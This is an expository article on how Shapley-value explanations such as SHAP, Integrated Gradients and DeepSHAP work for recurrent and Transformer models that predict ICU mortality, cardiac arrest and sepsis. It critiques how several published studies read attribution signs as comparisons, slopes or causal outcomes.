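# Shapley-Value Explanations of Deep Sequence Models on Clinical Time Series

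## Sequence models in intensive care and how Shapley values divide a prediction

A Shapley value is one party's share of a result that several parties produced together. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns a payoff and then splits it. In machine learning, the players are usually a model's inputs and the payoff is a single prediction. Shapley values have become popular among researchers who build risk models for intensive care. These models are neural networks that turn hours or days of measurements into a probability of death, sepsis or organ failure, without giving reasons for it. A Shapley explanation gives each measurement a signed number called an attribution. For example, an attribution of +0.05 for a lactate result assigns five percentage points of the predicted risk to that result, while a negative attribution means the result is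 credited with lowering the predicted risk.

A reader may take lactate's Shapley value for a fact about the network's arithmetic, a fact about how lactate relates to death in patients generally, or a forecast of what would happen if a doctor lowered the lactate. The calculation uses the network and, in most versions, other patients' records, but no information about the effect of treatment, so the value alone never justifies the forecast. How far it supports the other two readings depends on choices made by the person running the software, often by accepting a default.

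### From bedside measurements to a risk score

A bedside monitor records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation at least every few minutes. Laboratory values come from blood samples, which staff draw a few times a day, or more often when they are worried about a patient. One such value is lactate, a by-product of metabolism that builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. To feed both kinds of data into one network, researchers divide time into equal steps and build a grid with one row per time step and one column per variable. The grid covers a stretch of past time called the lookback window, and each entry, such as lactate at 14:00, is called a cell. A 24-hour window with hourly steps and 20 variables has 480 cells.

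The original record is less regular than the grid. Ten heart rates within one hour have to be reduced to one number. An hour without a lactate result also needs a value, which often comes from forward filling, meaning that the last measured value is repeated. Four lactate results in a day can fill a column of 24 cells this way, and about 20 of those cells are copies.

A recurrent network processes the grid one row at a time, oldest first, and carries a summary forward. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used type, the summary is a list of numbers $c_t$, the memory after time step $t$. At each step the network computes candidate new content $g_t$ from the current row and its own previous output. It also computes three lists of "gate" values between 0 and 1: a forget gate $f_t$, an input gate $i_t$ and an output gate $o_t$. The memory becomes $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t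 \odot g_t$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the output of the step is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. After the last row the network takes a weighted sum $y$ of the final output, and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-y})$ converts it into a probability. A lactate result from 20 hours ago reaches the score only through this chain of updates, so its contribution depends on the later rows, which help set the gates.

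An attention-based network processes all the rows at once. It turns each row into a vector and adds a code for the row's time, because the arithmetic that follows ignores order. From each vector it computes a query, a key and a content vector. The dot product of one row's query with another row's key gives a relevance score, and the softmax function turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one. The row's new representation is the weighted sum of all the content vectors. A Transformer stacks several such layers, and a last layer reduces the result to one number and squashes it as before. Here the old lactate result has a direct route to the output. The attention weights do not by themselves explain the prediction, because they have no sign to show whether a row raised or lowered it, and because very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction, a point that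 Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take from work on language models.

Recurrent networks and Transformers both work on hospital data. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a Transformer, and a StageNet with an added attention layer on MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. For predicting death, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived) was 0.958 for StageNet, 0.949 for the Transformer and 0.944 for StageNet with attention. For length of stay, the Transformer got 24% of cases right, and the other two got 58 to 59%.

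### The formula and a two-input example

Write $N$ for the set of all inputs and $d$ for their number. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The value function $v$ gives the model's score when only the inputs in a group are available, so the square bracket is the change in score when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is a weight equal to the probability that, in a random ordering of all $d$ inputs, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In it, $n!$ stands for $n\times(n-1)\times\dots\times1$, and $0!$ equals 1. The formula therefore gives the average change in score when $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. Rozemberczki,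 Watson and colleagues (2022) use this description as their definition in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither a high heart rate nor a high lactate, 0.20 with the high heart rate alone, 0.30 with the high lactate alone, and 0.60 with both. The two features can be added in two orders.

| Order of revealing | Heart rate adds | Lactate adds |
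|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, then lactate | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Lactate, then heart rate | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (the attribution) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The attributions sum to 0.50, the difference between 0.60 and 0.10. Individually, the two inputs would have added 0.10 and 0.20. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the averaging gives half of it to each. The split is even because the method treats the two inputs alike, not for any physiological reason.

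The lactate attribution of 0.30 is also not a slope, meaning the rate at which the prediction rises as one input increases and the others stay fixed. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have claimed that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and they find that no standard method supports this without strong extra assumptions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, gives the attribution for a linear model with independent inputs as $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, the weight times the input's deviation from its average. If each extra mmol/L of lactate adds 0.04 to the score and the average is 2.5, a patient at 1.5 gets an attribution of −0.04 even though the slope is positive.

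When features interact, a feature's Shapley value can even be positive when removing that feature would raise the prediction. Lundberg and Lee asked volunteers to explain a toy sickness score that is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, each symptom gets a Shapley value of +1, the average of adding 5 when it is counted first and subtracting 3 when it is counted second. Yet removing either symptom would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5. Lundberg and Lee found that the way people divided the credit agreed much better with Shapley values than with the values from rival methods. This is decent evidence that the split feels fair, but not that a positive value means the symptom is raising the patient's current score.

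### What the axioms guarantee

The case for Shapley values over other ways of sharing credit is that, as Shapley proved, only his formula satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole difference being explained. Symmetry requires two inputs that make the same difference to every group to get the same share. The null player axiom requires an input that never makes a difference to get zero. Linearity requires the shares to add when two value functions are added, so for a risk score that averages two networks, the attributions are the averages of the two networks' attributions.

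Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from three properties suited to models. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every group of inputs, its attribution does not fall. Missingness requires that an absent input gets zero attribution. Here "absent" describes an input that the explanation treats as absent, not a blood test that nobody ordered. A forward-filled lactate value reaches the network as an ordinary number, so it can receive a nonzero attribution.

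These guarantees all assume a value function $v$. Given $v$, there is exactly one fair division, but neither the theorem nor a trained network determines $v$.

### Absent, and compared with what

The example above assumed that the model has a score "without a high heart rate". But a network built for a grid of 480 cells needs 480 numbers, so removing a value means putting something else in its place. Computing an attribution therefore requires a definition of absence. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common definitions. Below, $F$ denotes the model, $x_S$ the patient's actual values in the group $S$, and $x'$ a reference, which is the input or set of inputs used for comparison.

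- With a single reference, absent cells take their values from one fixed grid: $v(S)=F(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is everything outside $S$.
- The interventional value function averages that quantity over many references, usually other patients' records. It ignores any correlation between the absent cells and the known ones.
- The conditional value function, $v(S)=E[F(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, averages only over values that are plausible given what is known.

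Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional version, then offer two optional assumptions to simplify the computation. Assuming that the inputs are independent turns the conditional version into the interventional one, and assuming that the model is linear lets a single average input replace all the references. The term "SHAP values" therefore covers several quantities, which differ when inputs are correlated, and researchers disagree about which is right.

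The choice of reference matters just as much, even when the type of value function is fixed. If the reference in the heart rate and lactate example is a patient who already has the high lactate, the starting score becomes 0.30. Revealing the lactate then changes nothing, and revealing the heart rate adds 0.30 in either order. The attributions are now 0.30 for heart rate and 0 for lactate, instead of 0.20 and 0.30, although the model, the patient and the prediction of 0.60 are the same. The earlier attributions explain why this patient's risk is higher than that of someone with neither sign, and the new ones explain why it is higher than that of someone with a high lactate alone. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where moving the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions from an even split to (0, 1).

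In intensive care, the baseline could be, for example, a healthy adult, the average patient on the unit, a sample of survivors, or the same patient a day earlier. No theorem determines which to use. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and little more can be said in general.

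### Probability or log-odds

One can divide up either the predicted probability $p$ or its log-odds, $y = \ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, which the network's last step converts into $p$. This choice is easy to miss because software often makes it automatically. In the running example, the four scores correspond to log-odds of −2.20, −1.39, −0.85 and 0.41. The attributions become 1.03 for heart rate and 1.57 for lactate, with a sum of 2.60. Their ratio barely changes, but the part that exists only when both signs are present shrinks from 40% of the total to 17%, so much of the apparent synergy came from the conversion to probability.

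With more inputs, their ranking can also change between probability and log-odds. SHAP's documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* explains that some inputs matter mostly for moving a prediction from moderate to near-certain, a step that is small in probability but large in log-odds. The sign of an attribution can change too. In an invented example with two inputs, the score is 0.50 with neither, 0.60 with A alone, 0.99 with B alone and 0.94 with both. In probability, A adds 0.10 when it comes first and removes 0.05 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, +0.025. In log-odds, the same two steps are +0.41 and −1.84, which average to −0.72.

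Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds rather than the probability. They consider a model that adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, with both references at zero. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the probability. If both are 100, each contributes 0.25. The first input's contribution halves even though the input doubles, because the probability cannot rise any further. This is a good reason to use log-odds when comparing attributions across patients, but clinicians think in probabilities. Either unit is defensible if the plot is labeled with it.

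### Methods that approximate or replace the sum

With 480 cells, the formula requires $2^{480}$ groups, roughly $3\times10^{144}$. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs. Every Shapley plot for a network that reads a full grid cell by cell therefore shows either approximate Shapley values or a different quantity that satisfies some of the same axioms.

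**KernelSHAP** treats the model as a black box. It switches random groups of inputs on and off, records the scores, and fits an additive model $\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to them, where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if not. An earlier method, LIME, did much the same with weights that its designers chose by intuition. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting,

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

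makes the regression return exact Shapley values when it includes every group. $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full group, which forces the fit to pass through those two scores. In the running example this fixes $\phi_0$ at 0.10 and the sum of the two attributions at 0.50. The remaining scores, 0.20 and 0.30, sit 0.10 and 0.20 above the start, so the fit has an excess of 0.20 to place somewhere. Least squares spreads it evenly, and the answer is again 0.20 and 0.30.

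In practice, KernelSHAP samples a small fraction of the groups. Rozemberczki and colleagues cite work showing that this leaves a small bias but much less random variation than an unbiased version of the method. By default, KernelSHAP also fills in absent inputs without regard to correlation. The *KernelShap* implementation in Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch networks, uses 25 samples by default. That is too few to estimate 480 separate attributions, so the user has to raise the number or group the cells. On hospital-sized datasets, the computation takes hundreds of hours.

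**Integrated Gradients** looks inside the network instead. The obvious shortcut is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input at the patient's actual values, but it fails where the output has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, though $x$ is responsible for the whole rise. Their remedy is to walk in a straight line from the reference to the patient and add up the gradients on the way:

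$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient, and $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the gradient for input $i$. The attributions sum to $F(x)-F(x')$. Usually, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The method requires a differentiable model and a meaningful reference.

Integrated Gradients computes a different quantity from the Shapley value defined above, although the two can agree. If heart rate $h$ and lactate $l$ are scaled so that 0 is the reference and 1 is the patient, the network $0.10+0.10h+0.20l+0.20hl$ reproduces the four scores of the example, and both methods return 0.20 for heart rate and 0.30 for lactate. If the last term is changed to $0.20h^2l$, the four scores and therefore the Shapley values stay the same, but Integrated Gradients returns 0.233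 and 0.267. The difference arises because Integrated Gradients depends on how the network behaves at values between the reference and the patient, which the Shapley formula does not use. The gap is wider for $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. With inputs 1 and 3 and references of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley formula gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective. They also suspect that the Shapley formula's mixtures of patient and reference values may be unlike anything in the training data and so produce odd attributions. A plausible example is a grid in which heart rate jumps between 140 and 75 from one hour to the next, depending on which cells are "present".

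**GradientSHAP** averages Integrated Gradients over many references. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) developed the underlying method, expected gradients, to avoid relying on a single reference. With a single reference, the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ gives zero credit to any input that equals its reference value, such as a lactate of 2.0 against a reference of 2.0, however much the model relies on it. Expected gradients draws a random reference from the data and a random point on the line between that reference and the input, computes the gradient there, multiplies it by $(x_i-x'_i)$ and averages over many draws. On 18 benchmark measures with synthetic, correlated inputs, it beat Integrated Gradients on nearly all, mostly by a little (3.73 against 3.67 on one measure, where plain gradients scored 0.10).

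The method's link to Shapley values is looser than its name suggests, because it averages Integrated Gradients and so inherits the differences just described. According to Captum's documentation, its version approximates SHAP values under the assumptions that the inputs are independent and the explanation is additive and linear. By default, it uses five samples, and it fills in zeros if the user supplies no references. Zero is the average of each variable in standardised data, but in raw data it means a pulse and blood pressure of zero and a temperature of 0 °C.

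**DeepSHAP** builds on DeepLIFT, an older technique that Shrikumar and colleagues designed to need only one backward pass through the network. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation for the patient with its activation for the reference. For each unit it computes a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input, and it chains the multipliers back to the inputs much as training chains gradients. The inputs' contributions sum to the difference in output between the patient and the reference. Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP, which reinterprets the multipliers in terms of Shapley values for each small component of the network. Captum's version, *deep lift shap*, runs DeepLIFT against each of several references and averages the results, again assuming independent inputs.

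Chaining makes the attributions less accurate. Captum's overview page, *attribution algorithms*, describes the results as approximate SHAP values for a linearised version of the network, which is not the network that produced the risk score. DeepSHAP is not always exact even for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single reference, although Sarpong and Commey say it is (a ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero). Such a network can compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$, and Shrikumar and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's standard "Rescale" rule then gives all the credit to the smaller input. Their second rule, RevealCancel, restores the even split, but Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* lists only Rescale as available for DeepSHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues add that two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT attributions, because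 chained differences do not obey the chain rule of calculus.

A more basic problem for clinical sequence models is that the Rescale rule only handles functions of one input, such as tanh. An LSTM multiplies gates by memory contents, and an attention layer multiplies weights by vectors. Both factors in these products depend on the patient's data, and Rescale does not specify how to divide credit between them. Shrikumar and colleagues listed recurrent networks as an open question. Anyone who applies DeepSHAP to an LSTM should find out how the software handles the gates, or at least check that the attributions sum to the right total.

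### Five choices and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey's survey describes these methods in terms of five choices that define an attribution: the value function (what it means for an input to be absent), the reference (what the patient is compared with), the path (the route from reference to patient), the perturbation distribution (which altered inputs count as nearby) and the conservation rule (what quantity a method passes back through the layers). No method needs all five. KernelSHAP depends on the value function and its references, Integrated Gradients on a reference and a path, DeepLIFT on a reference and a conservation rule, and LIME on a perturbation distribution. If two methods differ in any of these choices, we may learn nothing about the model from their disagreement about a patient.

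They turn this into ten items that a study should report, paraphrased here with hospital data in mind:

1. The model, its training data, and the exact output under explanation, such as probability or log-odds.
2. What counts as one input (a cell, a whole variable, an hour) and any rescaling before display.
3. The reference or set of references.
4. The value function or perturbation distribution.
5. The path, or the scheme for sampling groups of inputs.
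6. Which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not.
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds, and the resulting uncertainty.
8. A sanity check, for instance whether the attributions change when random numbers replace the network's weights.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness, the degree to which attributions match how the output depends on the inputs, and one of stability.
10. Known failure modes that apply, such as correlated inputs.

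Item 2 matters more for time series than for an ordinary table of patient characteristics, because how the inputs are grouped changes their Shapley values. In an extreme case, the score might rise by 0.25 only if the heart rate and all 24 hourly lactate cells are present. If each lactate cell counts as a separate input, the 25 inputs get 0.01 each, so lactate gets 0.24 in total and heart rate gets 0.01. If the lactate column counts as a single input, lactate and heart rate get 0.125 each.

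## A recurrent network for intensive care mortality and three readings of its signs

*Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* (Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee, 2021) gives an early Shapley explanation that covers a patient's whole grid. The researchers trained recurrent networks to distinguish patients who died in intensive care from those who survived, then colored each cell red or blue by the sign of its Shapley value. Their paper omits several items on Sarpong and Commey's checklist, including the reference, and later papers on cardiac arrest and sepsis have similar gaps. Without the reference, a red cell is hard to interpret, and authors tend to read too much into it.

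### The network and its 48-hour window

Na Pattalung and colleagues used data from three public databases. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from one Boston hospital, and eICU comes from hospitals across the United States. They kept each patient's first intensive care stay if it lasted more than 48 hours, which left 18,353 patients in MIMIC-III, 21,049 in MIMIC-IV and 36,283 in eICU. In each MIMIC database, 14% of these patients died in the unit, compared with 8% in eICU.

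The inputs were seven vital signs in hourly steps and 16 laboratory values in eight-hour steps, so a 48-hour window has 336 vital sign cells and 96 laboratory cells. If a step had several measurements, the cell held their median. Gaps were forward-filled, and a variable never measured in a patient was set to −1, a value that no real measurement of the listed variables can take.

The best model used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTM units and have two gates instead of three. One branch of the network processed the vital signs and another the laboratory values, and two further layers combined them into a score between 0 and 1. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 on MIMIC-III, 0.88 on MIMIC-IV and 0.91 on eICU. A GRU with vital signs alone did nearly as well, at 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89, while one with laboratory values alone reached only 0.69, 0.66 and 0.61. Shortening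 the window from 48 hours to eight lowered the area under the curve by at most 0.03.

Where the window ends affects what the score means. It ended at death or the last measurement for patients who died, and at discharge for survivors, so the network learned to distinguish the last two days of life from the last two days before leaving the unit. This is easier than forecasting death at an arbitrary moment, when nobody knows which patients are about to leave. The text describes the main example as a prediction made 48 hours before death, but according to the figure's caption and the study design, the network had the data from those 48 hours.

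The score also runs well above the real risk of death. Because few patients died, the authors repeated the records of those who did until both groups were equally large in training. If the score were perfectly accurate for a population in which half the patients die, a score of 0.86 would correspond to a risk of about 50% at MIMIC-III's death rate and about 35% at eICU's. The published accuracy on MIMIC-III, 0.80, is likewise the plain average of the sensitivity (0.70) and the specificity (0.90), as it would be if half the test patients had died. Shapley values divide up the score, so an attribution of +0.05 is five points of the score rather than five percentage points of real risk.

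### The patient with a score of 0.86

Na Pattalung and colleagues explained individual predictions with the SHAP software package, which they modified to handle a recurrent network with two input branches. They give the Shapley formula, mention that sampling can approximate it, and say that for deep networks SHAP assumes independent inputs and a linear model. They do not say which of the package's algorithms they ran or what they used as the reference. The independence assumption is false for their data, because the inputs include systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, and the mean is close to a weighted average of the other two.

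Their main example is a patient who died and whose score was 0.86. The figure shows the patient's measurements in a grid, with red for positive attributions and blue for negative ones. They point to rising bilirubin, blood urea nitrogen, clotting time and white cell count 40 hours before death, rising glucose at 16 hours, and a faster heart rate with falling oxygen saturation and blood pressure at four hours. They write that the probability of 0.86 "was constituted from these observations".

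By the efficiency axiom, the method instead divides the 0.86 into a starting score, which is the network's average output over the reference, and the attributions of all 432 cells, including the unremarkable ones, the forward-filled copies and any −1s. The attributions sum to 0.36 if the reference has an average score of 0.50, and to 0.66 if it is a sample of survivors averaging 0.20. The paper doesn't report the starting score, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.86 the colored cells account for.

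The colors also depend on the reference. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that accumulates when the kidneys fail, normally ranges from roughly 7 to 20 mg/dL, but it averaged 36.9 among the MIMIC-III survivors in this study. Suppose a linear model adds 0.002 to the score for each mg/dL, and a patient has a value of 30. Compared with a healthy adult at 14, the attribution is +0.032 and the cell is red. Compared with the average survivor, it is −0.014 and the cell is blue. A doctor who sees a raised urea value in blue might conclude that high urea lowers the score, when in this model more urea always raises it.

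### What a red cell can be taken to mean

A positive attribution invites at least three readings:

1. **Comparison:** this value raised the score relative to the reference.
2. **Slope:** raising this value further would raise the score.
3. **Outcome:** high values of this variable go with the bad outcome, or cause it.

Only the comparison reading follows from the definition of a Shapley value, provided "raised" means raised on average over the orders in which the inputs are revealed. Checking the slope reading requires changing the input and rerunning the model, or computing the gradient. An impossibility theorem proves that the slope reading can fail even when the Shapley values are exact. The outcome reading is a claim about patients, so checking it requires patient data, and a causal version requires a trial or strong causal assumptions. Even an accurate model can mislead about outcomes,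 because an input may be useful only for correcting the noise in another input.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a study of which explanations clinicians value, distinguishes the first two readings in its introduction. One of its examples of an explanation is a number for each feature's contribution, and another is a statement about how the output would change if a value changed.

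Readers rarely apply the slope reading to the sign alone. In the example patient, the paper links the rising risk to a faster heart rate and lower oxygen saturation, and nobody takes a red saturation cell to mean that more oxygen would raise the score. Clinicians infer the direction from the color and their own sense of whether the value is high or low. This works if the reference is what they regard as normal, but it can fail otherwise, as the urea example shows.

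Na Pattalung and colleagues move from the comparison reading to the outcome reading mostly by leaving out the word "predicted". Their caption explains red as "increased mortality risk", but the method supports only an increase in predicted risk. They also promise a "causal explanation behind the deep learning model". This could reasonably mean the causes of the network's output, but they later describe the attributions as information about "the factors that influence the risk". As support, they argue that the variables with the largest attributions match the medical literature on mortality. To their credit, they leave it to clinical staff to judge whether a highlighted value is relevant.

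Their tables suggest that a large attribution is a poor guide to how strongly a variable is associated with death. Glucose ranked among the three most important laboratory values in all three databases, yet in MIMIC-III it averaged 137 mg/dL in patients who died and 132 in survivors, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Lactate, which did not make the top three, averaged 3.8 mmol/L in patients who died and 1.9 in survivors. Lactate may have ranked lower because doctors order it selectively, so many of its cells may hold copies or −1s. Glucose could matter at both extremes, which an average would hide. Either way, the ranking describes how the network used its inputs and is not evidence that glucose matters more than lactate to a patient's survival. The ranking is also an unreliable guide to individual patients. Creatinine ranked near the bottom, yet the authors single out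 a large rise in creatinine when they explain their second example patient.

### "Protective" vital signs before a cardiac arrest

*Prediction of In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit* (Lee, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) makes the outcome reading more explicit. An LSTM processed 24 hours of six vital signs, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) used age, diagnoses and other facts known at admission, and a third model combined their outputs. The training data, from MIMIC-IV, included 452 patients with a cardiac arrest and 23,457 without. The combined model's area under the ROC curve was 0.85 at 13 hours before the arrest and 0.91 at one hour before.

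Lee and colleagues computed SHAP values for the LSTM only. The attributions therefore add up to the LSTM's output, which the last model can weigh differently depending on the random forest's output for the patient's history. They write that a blood pressure differed "from its average" but do not say whether this reference is the patient's own average or that of all patients. They do not discuss how correlation between the vital signs affects the attributions.

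They call a positive value a risk factor and a negative value "a protective factor". In medicine, a protective factor is a characteristic that makes an illness less likely, such as vaccination. The term does not fit here, because the attributions describe how the LSTM scored particular readings in the context of the others. For their first example patient, a systolic pressure above average raised the score six hours before the arrest, and a pressure below average raised it one hour before. Neither high nor low pressure was consistently protective, even for one patient on one day.

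The term "protective" is also risky because the model's inputs did not include treatments, a limitation the authors acknowledge. Some patients have normal blood pressure only because of a continuous drug infusion, and the LSTM cannot directly distinguish them from patients who maintain the same pressure unaided. If normal pressure lowers the score, the cell turns blue in both cases, even though calling it protective is nearly the opposite of the truth for the patient on drugs.

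Lee and colleagues also suggest that the charts help staff identify the organ failure behind an arrest and respond quickly, with intubation if oxygen saturation drops and with inotropic agents, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, if systolic pressure falls. Giving an inotrope because a pressure cell is red means assuming that a higher pressure would lower the score, that the drug would not change the other inputs for the worse (inotropes often speed up the heart), and that a lower score would mean a lower chance of arrest. The attribution supports none of these assumptions. The proposed treatments are sensible, but the reasons for them come from physiology and clinical trials. Doctors already give them for dangerously low readings, so the chart at most helps someone notice the reading sooner.

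### Sepsis models and agreement with medical knowledge

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. In *Explainable deep learning for early sepsis detection from ICU time-series data*, Mahmoud, Abdelmoreed and colleagues (2026) use the outcome reading to test the model. Their data came from the PhysioNet 2019 Challenge, a public competition dataset with hourly records of about 40,000 patients, about 7% of whom developed sepsis. One of the two best models was a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.96 on data they had balanced partly with synthetic sepsis cases.

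They computed a SHAP value for each variable at each of the last ten hours. For the convolutional network, they plotted one dot per prediction, with its position giving the attribution and its color showing whether the measured value was high or low. Unlike a sign alone, this shows whether high or low values tend to get positive attributions. The top contributors included chloride nine hours before the prediction, breathing rate one hour before, potassium three hours before and bicarbonate six hours before. High chloride and fast breathing went with positive attributions. They write that high potassium would "tend to decrease the risk", again omitting the word "predicted". Since all this matches known signs of sepsis, they conclude that the plot "validates" the model as well as explaining it.

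The match for breathing rate is real, since fast breathing is a classic feature of sepsis. The other matches are weak evidence because the explanations offered for them would fit either a positive or a negative sign. The authors say that *abnormal* chloride is common in patients with a metabolic disturbance linked to sepsis, and that potassium may reflect different physiological states. The mortality data in Na Pattalung and colleagues' tables illustrate the problem, although death is a different outcome from sepsis. Chloride was lower in patients who died than in survivors in MIMIC-III (103.9 against 105.3 mEq/L) but higher in eICU (106.8 against 104.3). In all three databases, potassium was slightly higher in patients who died.

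Chloride and bicarbonate are also puzzling because neither is on the paper's list of input variables. The authors replaced any variable that was missing more than 95% of the time with a yes-or-no flag for whether staff had done the test. If chloride was one of these, a "high" chloride in the plot means only that staff had tested for it, and the agreement with medical knowledge about chloride levels is a coincidence.

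Mahmoud and colleagues state no reference for their SHAP values and do not discuss correlation, though they relied on it elsewhere when they computed some missing diastolic pressures from the systolic and mean pressures. Treating the three pressures as independent when computing an explanation means running the network on combinations that this formula rules out. The paper also contains a map of gradients for one patient, which suits the slope reading, at least for small changes. But the authors describe both the gradients and the SHAP values as showing each variable's influence on the prediction, so a reader would not learn that the two measure different things.

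More careful reporting helps, but it does not prevent researchers from misreading the signs. Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, used the same Challenge data and state their reference, a sample of the training data. They also warn against treating a Transformer's attention weights as a measure of causal importance. Yet they infer from the signs of the SHAP values that moving away from the normal range raises the predicted risk. The signs alone cannot show this, because the reference consists of intensive care patients, many of whom have values far from normal.

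| Study | Reference | Correlation between inputs | Wording that goes beyond the comparison reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na Pattalung and colleagues, mortality | Not stated | Notes that SHAP assumes independence, with no check or remedy | "factors that influence the risk" (outcome) |
| Lee and colleagues, cardiac arrest | "Average", without saying whose | Not discussed for SHAP | "a protective factor" (outcome) |
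| Mahmoud and colleagues, sepsis | Not stated | Not discussed for SHAP | High potassium levels "tend to decrease the risk" (slope and outcome) |
| Taparugssanagorn and colleagues, sepsis | Sample of the training data | Plots the correlations, but separately from SHAP | "deviations from normal physiological ranges increase the predicted sepsis risk" (slope) |

### How doctors respond to such charts

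Loose wording would do little harm if clinicians ignored the charts or understood them better than the researchers who publish them. There is little evidence on either point, and most of it concerns whether people like explanations or follow advice. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of tree-based models, concedes that people without training can misinterpret SHAP explanations and that it did not examine how clinicians understand the ones it presents.

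*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a controlled experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each went through 16 patient cases on a computer and chose doses of two drugs. Depending on the case, they saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's suggestion with an explanation. The AI's suggestions shifted the prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation had no further effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to whether the explanations had influenced them. The explanations were a simple display of feature importance rather than Shapley values, and the outcome was the dose, so the experiment measured acceptance of advice rather than understanding. Still, it is a good reason to discount surveys in which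 clinicians say that explanations help them.

Cardiovascular professionals interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* gave SHAP charts strong support, often because the charts agreed with their clinical experience. One participant liked that the chart put a blood marker of heart strain at the top, as expected. Another admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", though a short explanation cleared up most of the confusion about axes and units. Some understandably asked for lines showing the normal ranges, but if the attributions use average intensive care patients as their reference, such lines would wrongly encourage clinicians to interpret them relative to normal values. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of studies on health professionals' views, found that they regard decimals, negative values and outputs that do not add up to 100%, all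 of which appear in a typical Shapley chart, as confusing and potentially misleading.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing understanding. The experiment used QCancer, a regression tool that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and patient characteristics. In an earlier study it cites, British general practitioners who saw QCancer's estimates changed their inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time and reversed their decision 3% of the time. A follow-up study added a chart of each feature's weight, but the chart improved neither trust nor uptake. Its researchers suspected that the doctors had found the chart hard to understand.

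Rago and colleagues pursued these open questions by comparing SHAP charts with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets only one feature to its reference value and reports how much the prediction changes. Members of the public and medical students read descriptions of fictitious patients with either a SHAP chart, an Occlusion chart or the Occlusion results in words. Both methods used the same stated reference, a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the patient's sex with a body mass index of 25, and the charts printed each feature's reference value next to the patient's own. The researchers asked participants how well they understood the explanations and also tested their comprehension objectively.

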